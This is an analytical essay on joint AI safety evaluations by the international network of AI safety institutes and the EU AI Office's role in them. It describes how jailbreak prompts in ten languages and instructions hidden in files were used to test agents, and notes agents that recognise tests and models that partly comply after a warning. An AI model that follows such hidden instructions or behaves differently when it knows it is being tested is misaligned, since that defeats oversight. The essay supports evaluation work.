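In San Francisco in November 2024, members endorsed the statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI systems. According to the European Commission, it sets out six aspects of a robust risk assessment: actionable insights, transparency, comprehensive scope, multistakeholder involvement, iterative processes and reproducibility. This means an assessment should help someone decide what to do, show how the assessors reached their conclusions, cover the full range of risks and draw on people outside the body that carries it out. Assessors should repeat it as models change, and another team should be able to get the same result.

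Few evaluators would object to any of this, which probably made it easier for ten members to agree. But the criteria leave the practical choices open. Two laboratories could publish their methods in full and still give the same model different instructions, tools and amounts of time. The U.S. Department of Commerce noted in its launch fact sheet that each member worked in its own context and the network would ask experts how to put the shared approach into practice.

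Results were hard to reproduce even on a simple test. In the weeks before the meeting, three institutes gave one model the same school mathematics questions and got different scores.

### The joint testing exercises

That test was part of a pilot, the first of three joint testing exercises that the network has published. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports to record what each member did. The table combines its findings on the AI Office with details of the main tests.

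| Tests | Members that ran them | Models | Material | Attempts per task | AI Office's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Not stated | None |
| Safeguards in different languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | One | Input to discussions |
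| Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | One | None |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | United Kingdom, AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks | Ten | Ran tests and analysed the records |

The last column may understate the office's work. The pilot report names only the three institutes that led it and credits the other members with unspecified "input". Adan and colleagues also caution that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work.

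### How a mathematics score rose by six points

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. One of their benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The members knew that GSM8K was probably too easy to reveal differences between good models, but they mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

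All three institutes gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the American institute reported 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams shared their code and the model's answers, and found two causes of the differences. One was the limit on the length of an answer, measured in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The other was the parser, the program that picks the final answer out of the model's text. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

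Such settings can cause a model to get no credit for a problem it can solve. For example, a model asked how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8 might write that there are 96 and add that this is 8 dozen. A parser that takes the last number in the text records 8 and marks the answer wrong. If the token limit is too low, the model may run out of space before it states any answer.

On a test of 1,000 questions, Singapore's original score would mean 101 wrong answers and its corrected score 38. The testing software would have caused the other 63 apparent mistakes, about 62% of the original 101. If the questions had measured knowledge of poisons, and regulators had agreed to act on any model scoring above 90%, the original settings would have led to action in the United States, where the model scored 96.4%, but not in Singapore, where it scored 89.9%.

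Debugging could not resolve a larger gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers. The test uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answer that is correct) and recall (the share of the correct answer that the model gives). If a four-word answer shares three words with a five-word correct answer, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67.

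The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3%. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5%. The American team spent longer on its prompt, with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, and got 82.7%. Each score is correct for its prompt, but the American figure is closer to what the model can do with a carefully written prompt, while the British figure is closer to what a casual user might get. For a dangerous skill, a regulator would usually want the higher figure, because attackers will also refine their prompts. A company and a regulator could therefore report honest scores more than nine points apart unless they agreed beforehand on what the test should measure.

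### Safeguards in ten languages

On the pilot's remaining benchmark, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The American institute had given the model solved examples only in English. The members concluded that they needed native speakers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a paper for the Paris summit, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders of the next exercise.

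*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), and native speakers checked the translations.

The safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, with results within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

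Answers like these are hard to grade automatically. Singapore used another language model to grade them, and people in each participating institute reviewed its decisions. Adan and colleagues report that the grader disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese, which would be about 130 of 700 answers. Vij and colleagues concluded that automated grading was promising as a baseline but still needed human oversight.

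The EU is listed as a participant, but there is little evidence of what it did. Adan and colleagues credit the AI Office with input to the discussions and to the analysis of a separate cybersecurity strand that the British institute ran. France did more, contributing its own cybersecurity benchmark and analysing the French answers.

### Leaks and fraud by agents

The exercise of July 2025 was the largest the network had run, and every member except the United States took part. It tested AI agents, first on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and then on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

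In the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. Still others required care, such as noticing a password in a list of messages the agent had to publish.

The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools.

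The Canadian institute's analysis of Farsi shows that a pass rate can mislead. Both models did better in Farsi than in English on harmless tasks, including those with hidden instructions. The analysts suspected that the agents were simply worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator who looked only at the score might conclude that the safeguards were stronger in Farsi.

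Automated grading was also less reliable than in the earlier exercise. The two grading models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the 156 tasks in each language, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. In one case, a grading model noted that the agent had started a forbidden task but still recorded an outright refusal.

### The AI Office's hacking tests

The AI Office, the British institute and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open models, which the report calls E and F. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking a code. The tests used 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. Each model attempted every task ten times in the standard set-up, for a total of 1,190 attempts per model.

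The three members then changed the set-up to see what affected the scores:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Asking the agent to reason step by step | No significant effect |
| Taking away its Python or command-line tool | Slightly lower scores, because agents found workarounds |
| Making more attempts at each task | Less uncertainty up to five attempts, then little change |
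| Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random | Lower scores for Model E and little change for Model F |

Model E issued more than twice as many different commands on Intercode at the highest temperature as at the lowest, but its average score was 39% lower. The report's closing summary mistakenly attributes this decline to Model F.

The choice of benchmark affected the results much more than any setting did. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. How capable it appears at hacking therefore depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator picks.

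Results also depend on how evaluators count successes. Each model solved about half of the Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others. Suppose a model always solves 20 of the 79 tasks, solves 39 of them half the time and never solves the other 20. Its average success rate is 50%, but it solves 75% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying until something works.

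Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues thought more capable models would probably have worked around such faults.

This appears to be the first technical evaluation the AI Office published, since by one count it had carried out none as of March 2025. Its staff ran the same tests as two other teams and reviewed the records with them. That is useful experience for a regulator that may have to repeat a company's evaluation.

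However, Adan and colleagues describe the EU's role as "execution without design", because they found no sign that it had created tasks, measures or methods. The Cybench software came from CAISI, although the United States did not take part, and the statistical method came from the British institute. Kenya, by contrast, wrote ten new fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The reports do not show whether either member wanted a different role.

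Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network, but Singapore and South Korea followed up on the leaks work by themselves. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as taking on a new employee.

### What the members agreed in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement that followed the network's San Diego meeting. Evaluators should:

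- decide what they are testing for before they begin
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the test
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and make tests resemble real conditions
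- consider different languages and cultures

The members did not settle whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, or which details to keep secret. They also disagreed about how flexible a report template should be, and did not yet know how best to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

In July they turned part of this into practical guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. Under this guidance, evaluators should always score answers the same way when they compare models. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

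Evaluators should also use separate questions for improving a prompt and for the final score. Otherwise they could tune the prompt to the particular questions and overestimate the model's performance. With 200 questions, they might use 140 to 160 to improve the prompt and save the rest for scoring. They should record the model's version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on, and keep complete logs. If another model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions.

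The guidance covers only part of what the AI Office needs. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, models' tendencies, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, and the Commission has to decide whether a result shows a serious risk, so the office would have to find methods for both elsewhere. According to UK AISI, the network plans to address agents next.

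### Reusing results in other countries

A company that has tested a model for the AI Office may also have to satisfy regulators elsewhere. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that the EU should make its reports useful to those regulators. If one set of tests and documents is cheaper than a separate set for each country, companies will have a commercial reason to follow the European format even where no law requires it.

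Christoph sees evaluation, documentation and incident reporting as parts of one process. Tests produce claims about a model's risks, documents let others examine those claims, and incidents reveal what the tests missed. He wanted the AI Office to publish a common format for test summaries before enforcement began in August 2026. Each summary would identify the model version, the evaluators and their access, the methods used to bring out the model's abilities, the statistics and the hazards covered. Regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge, without repeating the test, whether the evidence met their own standards.

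Christoph does not want every laboratory to use the same method, since different methods can reveal different risks. He also accepts that his economic argument works best for countries that import AI. Governments with their own AI industries may prefer a domestic system, even at higher cost, because it builds local expertise.

The pilot suggests that a summary alone would not be enough. On the mathematics test, the American and Singaporean teams used the same model, the same eight examples and step-by-step reasoning. Their entries in Christoph's format might have looked almost identical, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams found the reason only by comparing code and transcripts.

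A common format would still help regulators see which results they could reasonably compare. To rely on a result in an important case, they would also need the logs, which evaluators should keep under the network's guidance. Sharing logs is easy for an open model but much harder for a company's unreleased one.

### Old models and new ones

The joint exercises provide little evidence of how dangerous the newest models are. The members knew that leading models already did very well on two of the pilot's benchmarks. The agents of 2025 were also much weaker than those that followed, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later. Model E repeated exactly the same command at least three times in a row in 29% of the attempts examined, and Model F often gave up.

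The members could reply that they were studying methods rather than ranking models. Released models suited that purpose because several institutes could run them and share the results freely. A parser that misreads answers or a task that names the wrong file can distort the score of any model, old or new.

But some of these lessons may not apply to newer models. The 2025 models gained almost nothing from budgets above a million tokens per attempt. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might make better use of a larger budget, and the network's 2026 guidance refers evaluators to later British work in which larger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks. If the AI Office kept the old limit, it could underestimate a new model's abilities, so it would need to measure the limit's effect again for each generation.

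Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. In the 2025 exercise, some agents openly treated a task as a simulation. The network now advises evaluators to report such remarks, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The members regard how to measure this as an open research problem.

### Influence on European rules

The clearest documented link between the network's methods and EU rules is a footnote in the 2026 guidance that cites the Code of Practice. The Code requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory) and reproducibility. The footnote shows that the drafters considered the Code relevant, but not whether the AI Office suggested the citation.

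American influence on the guidance is easier to document. The network says the guidance builds on existing work, most notably NIST's advice on automated tests. NIST had already said that February's consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts and CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. If the AI Office asked evaluators to follow the guidance, it would bring some American testing practice into European supervision. That might suit American developers who already work with CAISI.

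The network could plausibly have influenced the Code. The AI Office was preparing the Code in the months after coordinating the statement on risk assessment, and both texts ask for reproducible results. But reproducibility is an ordinary scientific standard. Christoph notes that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the same three requirements for European evaluations, along with results that can be reused elsewhere. The Code's drafters could easily have found these ideas outside the network. The agent exercise came out in the same month as the Code, too late to have much effect on it, and the 2026 documents came later.

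The joint tests, which involved 1,190 attempts per model, may also have influenced the Commission's July 2026 rules on the speed of its access to models, though any experienced evaluator could have recommended the same rules. The Commission asked companies about their outside evaluators in August 2026, soon after the network issued guidance for such evaluators, but it already had a reason to ask under the Code.

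The network's methods have had few opportunities to enter European technical standards so far. According to Christoph, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working mainly on rules for high-risk AI systems in February 2026, not on general-purpose models. He adds that the AI Office acknowledges in its own guidelines that agreed methods for evaluating models are lacking. Until a European standard covers general-purpose models, a network method is more likely to reach companies through the Code or through what the AI Office accepts as good evidence.
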